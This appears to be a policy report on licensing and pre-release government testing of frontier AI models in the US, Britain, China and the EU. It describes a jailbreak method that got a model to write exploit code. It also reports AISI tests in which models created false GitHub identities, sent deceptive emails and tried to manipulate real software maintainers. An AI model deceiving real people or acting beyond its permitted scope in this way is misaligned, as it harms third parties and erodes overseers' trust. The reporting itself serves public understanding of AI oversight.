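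Delay can also prevent serious harm. The FDA refused to approve thalidomide after other countries had approved it. But that was one drug with an identifiable harm, and it does not show that an AI regulator would stop the right models.

A country that holds back its AI developers when others do not may lose ground without making the world much safer. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell accept that developers might move to countries with looser rules. But they point out that European drug regulators, who used to ask for less evidence than the FDA, gradually moved towards its standards. Many observers now consider the European regulators stricter than the FDA.

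Critics also worry that an approval requirement would protect established companies. A large developer can spread the cost of a regulatory department over many products, while a newcomer may run out of money waiting for its first approval. The AI Now Institute, which is otherwise sympathetic to the FDA, calls the agency "a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition". It also notes that Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and asks whether it would bring stronger scrutiny or simply favour incumbents.

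This objection is difficult to answer because approval seems to work best in a concentrated industry. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that it may require an industry with few enough companies for a regulator to watch. The barriers to entry that worry critics may therefore also make approval easier to run. A threshold based on computing power would spare most small companies, but as training becomes more efficient, more of them will be able to build dangerous models without reaching it. Lowering the threshold to catch those models would again burden small companies.

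The burden of an approval requirement would depend partly on how much testing developers already do. In drug regulation, the main cost is the required experiments, and the agency's own decision adds comparatively little. The largest AI developers already run many tests of the kind a regulator would want, so their extra costs would come mostly from additional tests, delay and refusals, while a newcomer would have to pay for nearly all of the required testing as well.

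The AI Now Institute's main reply is that approval makes companies produce knowledge they would otherwise have no reason to produce. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. The institute thinks ordinary fines provide a much weaker motive than a ban on selling a product without evidence, because large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

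This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weaker one for a veto. A law could require developers to run the same tests and publish the results without making release depend on them, and the institute thinks documentation requirements alone would be a major improvement. A veto would have an advantage over a reporting requirement if developers responded to the requirement with vague or selective evidence. The difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed in August suggests this is a reasonable concern.

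How much the public learned would also depend on how much the regulator published. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs, and companies must publish some of their data. An AI regulator would have to keep some findings secret, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. If it classified most of its findings, they would benefit the regulator and the company under review far more than other developers or independent researchers.

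### Who would decide

American proposals differ over which body should review AI models and how much power it should have. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include their code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

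The bill does not make release depend on passing a test, though news coverage and summaries can make the requirement sound like a licence. The developer receives a formal report that identifies the risks, but the bill does not allow the department to withhold permission because the report is bad. It also sets no deadline for testing and does not require the department to finish before release. The department might argue that a developer hasn't taken part until testing is complete, but the bill does not define taking part.

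By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the bill would require testing but not approval. It might still lead to an approval requirement, because within 360 days of enactment the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This arrangement is close to the gradual approach that Carpenter and Ezell favour, and it would give a future regulator some evidence.

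The ban on deploying a model without taking part covers access outside the developer's custody, including open-weight release, so it would not apply to a model that the company used only in-house. The duty to take part is broader, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask for information early, though it could not order the company to stop.

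The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker Legisletter's page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. A separate draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a title on AI systems, with headings that match the bill's main provisions.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building advanced systems and get its final approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call. Companies would also need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A charter would cover the whole company, so losing it could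 hurt a developer much more than having a single model refused.

Besides requiring approval, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which Stan says covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold, until the new department was fully staffed and had set its rules. The pause would have no end date, so a Congress that disliked AI development could prolong it by withholding money for staff.

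Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted these characteristics. Mild deception in an artificial test is very different from a sustained effort to mislead a company's staff, and a broad reading could rule out useful models before anyone had weighed their benefits. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the agency the more flexible task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

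Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

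A government could instead turn an existing testing institute into a regulator. In the United States that would probably be CAISI, in the Commerce Department. A Senate bill in the previous Congress, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence*, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the same department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. More recently, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act discussion draft section by section*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a bill that would establish CAISI in law. This would stop an administration from renaming or closing the centre at will, but would not by itself give the centre the power to refuse a release.

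A testing institute would bring staff who already know how to test frontier models, while a new department would have to recruit them. The Energy Department has an advantage in classified work. But once an institute could block developers' products, companies that now volunteer information might hand over only what the law required, so Congress would have to give the institute compulsory access at the same time as the veto.

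The institute would also have to decide whether a model was safe enough. Testers such as Britain's AISI can avoid that question by reporting, for example, what share of the flaws in some software a model found, and leaving others to decide what to do. A licensing regulator would have to decide whether that share was too high, give reasons and defend them to a company that could not sell its model as a result.

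## Government testing in the United States and Britain

The US and British governments both have institutes that test frontier models before release, but neither institute can block a release or force a developer to hand over a model. In the summer of 2026, the US government nevertheless forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own, all without a licensing law. Critics on the left and right concluded that American testing was voluntary in name only.

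### The June executive order

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (Executive Order 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems. It tells agencies to strengthen their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. A separate section gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a procedure for new AI models.

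The procedure starts with a classified set of standard tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order's definition mentions no other kind of danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen would apparently not be covered.

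A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, this access comes before any private preview, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the order had been in force in April and Anthropic had chosen to take part, officials would have seen Mythos Preview before its roughly 50 partners did.

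The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The aim is to give defenders a head start, and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help. The order sets no standard that a model must pass and does not say what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. Reaching the threshold brings a model into the procedure but does not bar its release.

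The order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but the assurance is limited. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, and a third prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

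Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but has no say in whether the NSA labels it as covered. Breaking Defense (2026) reported his objection that the agency decides this using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The NSA would probably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, but once a model is on sale, the agency could test it as any customer could.

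### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreements with developers well before the order. It has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five.

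The agreements cover joint research as well as testing. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that had not been released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. This lets testers see what an attacker could get by breaking through the safeguards, since an ordinary version may simply refuse to help with an attack. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place on classified systems.

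In the autumn the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's agreements are voluntary, and it leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its remit is broader than that of the NSA's benchmark, which covers only hacking. The centre also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did not need Z.ai's agreement to assess the released model, but would have needed it to examine the model before release.

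### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The White House had started to intervene in releases before the June order. In the spring it asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shakeel Hashim discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently feared that people would misuse the model, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Hashim noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, at the risk of worsening its already poor relationship with the administration.

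On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

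Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter did not give details of the security concern.

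The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

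If those results are right, the Amazon method gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it used, so others could repeat the comparison. The results do not show whether a better version of the method could have given attackers access to more of Mythos's capabilities, which seems to be what worried officials.

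Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun work on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft rates each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since it seems to have needed little more than a simple request. In June there was no agreed scale, so officials and the company had no common way to decide whether the finding justified withdrawing a product.

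The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence when exports pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

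Mayer Brown believes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

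Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department had therefore removed a widely used product within hours, without the wide consultation that the June order requires even to label a model.

On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily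 strong".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked his decision to lift the restrictions with promises from Anthropic, including one to look actively for security risks and deal with them, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by the German broadcaster DW. On the same day, Anthropic published its own commitments to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. Several of these extended work it was already doing, but Anthropic made the commitments while its best model was off the market.

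### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models when Fable went offline. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a few partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

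OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on June 26. It had about 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. Accounts differ slightly on how much control the government had over the list. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. OpenAI wrote more vaguely that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

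In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems. The company had accepted the delay because it considered this the surest way to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI judged that Sol, the most capable of the three models, had not reached the company's highest threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

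CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the models went on general release two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from the government's leadership, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

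### The unpublished framework

Both episodes happened before the procedure in the June order was ready. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not describe it or name the companies that had seen it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to read it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

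The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. Most public information about it comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though one source told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model, as close as possible to its finished form, for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

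During those 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to it. If this means the developer's own staff, the framework would cover internal use, which most rules barely address. A company could then be unable to use its best model for research while it waited, which would make taking part considerably more burdensome.

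Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. The government cannot hold back a Chinese model that its developer has already put online, but excluding such models means the framework does not address some of the systems that most worry U.S. officials. American developers of open-weight models disagree about how the exclusion affects them. They avoid a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

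In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or which companies had access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Voluntary testing or licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to one, but argues that OpenAI could not treat a government request as optional when it had just watched the same government shut down its main rival's best model. He also worries that, without public rules, an administration could play favourites. It could secretly give one political party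 early access to a powerful model, or hold up a company while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, reached a similar conclusion from the right. When Trump signed the June order, Ball called it a disguised preapproval system, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he wrote that events had proved him correct. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies affected.

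The administration maintains that the whole process is voluntary, and some outside analysts at first read the order similarly. In early June, before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the think tank CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as evidence that the administration had little appetite for regulating the industry.

| When (2026) | What the government did | Could the company legally refuse? | What happened next |
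|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June |
| June 12 | Required an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Anthropic shut off both models; Fable returned on July 1 |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Yes | General release on July 9, after CAISI testing |
| August | Presented the finished framework to leading developers | Yes, as far as the public knows | The companies agreed to it |

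The administration is right about the law, because the June order lacks the compulsory tests and the veto that approval regulation requires. The action against Anthropic was compulsory, but it came after release and did not follow from a required test, so it was closer to a product recall than to a refused licence.

In practice, the GPT-5.6 episode looked much more like licensing. OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plan because the government asked. Government testers examined the model, and the company waited for a signal before releasing it widely. OpenAI's own caution is unlikely to explain this, since the company announced that it disliked the arrangement. It said it went along because this would get the models to the public sooner, which suggests that it expected more trouble if it refused.

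The evidence comes from a few weeks when the rules were unfinished, and OpenAI described the delay as a short-term step. The administration's account would be more convincing if a developer released a covered model without taking part and the government did nothing. But as long as Commerce can repeat what it did to Anthropic, developers have to allow for that possibility regardless of the framework's terms.

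Much of the criticism is about the lack of rules rather than the government's power to stop a release. A formal licensing law would normally set a standard for companies to meet and a deadline, require reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic had none of these. Conner thinks a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian agency instead of leaving so much of it to national security officials.

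### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI also tests only by agreement, and it has even less leverage. Most of the companies it deals with are American, so the British government would find it harder to pressure them than the US government did in June.

AISI has still had early access to important models, including Fable 5, whose safeguards it attacked in the weeks before launch. It also publishes some of its results. In the spring it released details of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. James Aung of AISI pointed out that the tests did not cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version OpenAI was about to give to defenders of critical systems, though a reader could easily have assumed they did.

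In July 2026, AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off important filters against cyber misuse to see what the models would do without them. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

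The counts of 17 and two actions do not reliably compare the models. AISI explained that the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so one bad decision early in a test could have led to several of them. Ordinary customers would also have used the models with the filters in place. But the tests showed that both models would deceive real people to complete a task. AISI's researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to outside targets.

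The tests also showed that moving evaluations from a company to a public body does not by itself make them safer for everyone else. Anthropic's models had gone online by accident before their break-ins, but AISI chose to connect the models it tested and did not have adequate controls on what they could reach. It is now building stricter network controls and a system for monitoring tests as they run.

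In September the US government asked that American agencies see new models first, and AISI lost its early access. AISI depends on agreement for that access, so it has no legal means of contesting this. It can still test a model once it is on sale, as any researcher can, but that is too late to influence the decision to release it. Conner lists the sharing of models with foreign governments as a question the unpublished framework leaves open, so neither AISI nor the public can tell how long the restriction might last.

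### Fixes before release

Government testing is most useful if it finds faults while the developer can still repair them privately. The summer's events provide only limited evidence that it does so. Anthropic's two statements about Fable describe extensive testing by CAISI's colleagues and AISI before launch, but do not mention any particular fault that government testers found and the company then fixed. Amazon's researchers found the method that led to the withdrawal after the model was public.

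CAISI's part in Fable's return is better documented. It tested the new filter before the public got the model back, so the government did not have to rely only on Anthropic's claim that the filter worked. But somebody else had discovered the fault it was meant to fix. The filter also made Fable more annoying for programmers, and it prevented little harm if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

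Altman's remarks about GPT-5.6 come closer to what advocates of early testing hope for. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in the weeks before the general release. But those talks don't show that testing led to the changes, and changing the list of customers would be very different from repairing a safeguard. Altman also had good reason to describe the talks warmly on the day his company's models finally went on sale.

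The public may never learn of a fault that a developer fixes before launch, particularly if the test was classified or the fault would embarrass the developer. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of CAISI's agreements, and some of the centre's 40-odd evaluations may well have led to such improvements. A short public note after each release could state how many serious faults the testers reported and how many the developer fixed. This would help outsiders judge whether the testing works, and it would not tell attackers how to exploit the faults.

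## Legal duties in China and the European Union

China and the European Union set out developers' duties in published laws, and the companies these laws cover must comply. In China, many generative AI services must pass two levels of government review before the public can use them. The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but requires them to assess the risks and report to a regulator that can later order changes.

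### Which services China checks

China's main rules are the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translation in AGORA). They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, says that in practice this means nearly all public chatbots and image generators, and possibly some products for business customers.

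At first, filing was just paperwork. Under rules from March 2022, a company that used an algorithm to recommend videos or news had to file its details within ten working days of launch. The 2023 measures refer to that procedure, but regulators also created a much more demanding one for large generative models. Companies often go through both.

A company that builds its service on a model that another company has already filed registers the service with the local internet regulator and does not have to submit a security assessment report.

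The filing duty applies to services offered to the public in China, so a developer doesn't have to file if it uses a model in-house or sells it only abroad. According to Bit Wise, the extra hurdles might lead some companies to focus on business customers, or to launch overseas while they wait for a decision at home.

### What developers test

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, such as defamation.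 The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more on each core-values and discrimination risk and 20 or more on each of the others. It then picks at least 1,000 of them at random, and people grade the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Software grades the answers to another sample of at least 1,000 questions, and the same 90% threshold applies.

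The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than it suggests. But it is an average across all the risks. If 50 of 2,000 questions were about terrorism and extremism, a model could fail all 50 and still score 97.5%. A single pass mark also gives a rude generalisation about people from one province the same weight as a call for violence.

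Testers also use two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. If testers draw 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

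The standard also covers training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy". Before training, the developer must filter all its data, and a manual check of at least 4,000 items should find at least 96% of them acceptable. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates the list every week.

Several companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

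### Two rounds of government review

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, gives the most practical account of the procedure. A company first gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office and carries out its own assessment. It then submits the results with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.

The company also gives officials test accounts, some with its moderation filters on and some with them off, so that they can see how much the company relies on the filters. American testers ask developers for models with weakened safeguards for a similar reason.

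The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A service that passes gets a filing number, while a company that fails at the national stage has to start a new filing.

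Bit Wise contrasts two scholars' views of this system. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by refusing to accept registrations until they were satisfied. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since companies receive a number only after officials have tested the service. China therefore has approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, even though Article 17 mentions only an assessment and a filing.

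Beijing officials reported in February 2026 that giving companies individual guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and registration two to three. Beijing may well be faster than other places, since it has handled more filings than any other city and runs four service stations that check applications before companies submit them. The city also plans to let these stations register some products themselves, with officials checking a sample afterwards, according to Qianlong's report on a city press conference, *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026).

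China's two-month review is much shorter than the FDA's ten-month review of a new drug. That is encouraging for people who want an approval requirement elsewhere, but Chinese officials mostly check a model's answers to questions. Testing whether a model could plan a cyberattack would probably take them longer.

By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications and features that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they filed in all of 2025.

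These figures show that the authorities can process many services, but not how strict they are, because the CAC publishes only the successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again, though some may be stuck doing this for a long time.

The CAC's notice also lists only one change to an existing filing in September and October, but developers update their models far more often. The standard requires companies to arrange their own reassessment after important updates, so many updated models probably reach the public without another government test.

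### Dangers the Chinese tests leave out

Nearly all of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. The list does not include a model's ability to find flaws in software, help develop a pathogen or escape human control. An answer that explained how to make a bomb would presumably fail as prohibited content, but a test of ordinary answers does not measure how much help a model would give a determined attacker who got around its refusals. The standard does require developers to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to defend against some attacks on the model itself.

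Much recent rule-making has extended the system to new kinds of product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, traces the regulations from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to new measures in 2026 on AI services that interact like humans. The CAC's September and October filings included one such service and three that run on phones.

The authorities continue to supervise products after filing and launch. During the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, Beijing officials removed 57 apps, 2,337 accounts and about 92,800 pieces of rule-breaking content, according to Qianlong. These actions again seem to have been mainly about content and conduct online.

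Some Chinese experts want tests for more extreme dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a World Internet Conference report, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but the report does not represent the position of any company or government.

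If Beijing followed this advice, the filing system would be an obvious place to add such tests. Officials already get access to unfiltered models before launch and can block a service from launching until they are satisfied. But they would need different tests and people with the skills to run them.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

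The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers more models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also give a model below the threshold that classification.

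A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may therefore have to do so while still training the model, long before a Chinese company would need to apply for a filing number. But the developer can continue training and release the model without asking the Commission for permission.

The developer must also red-team and otherwise test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents within set deadlines. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

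Developers must comply with the Act, but signing the code is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects the others to meet the requirements of the code's chapters in another way.

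Under the safety chapter, developers write a safety framework covering all their models with systemic risk, and a report on each model. The report describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally receive it by the time the model goes on the market. Developers must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same dangers that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers. As in California, developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

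The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The exception for a failed search is understandable in a field with so few experienced testers, but it makes the requirement weakest when evaluators are scarce.

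### The AI Office's powers

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The office can now demand documents and information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, though a recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

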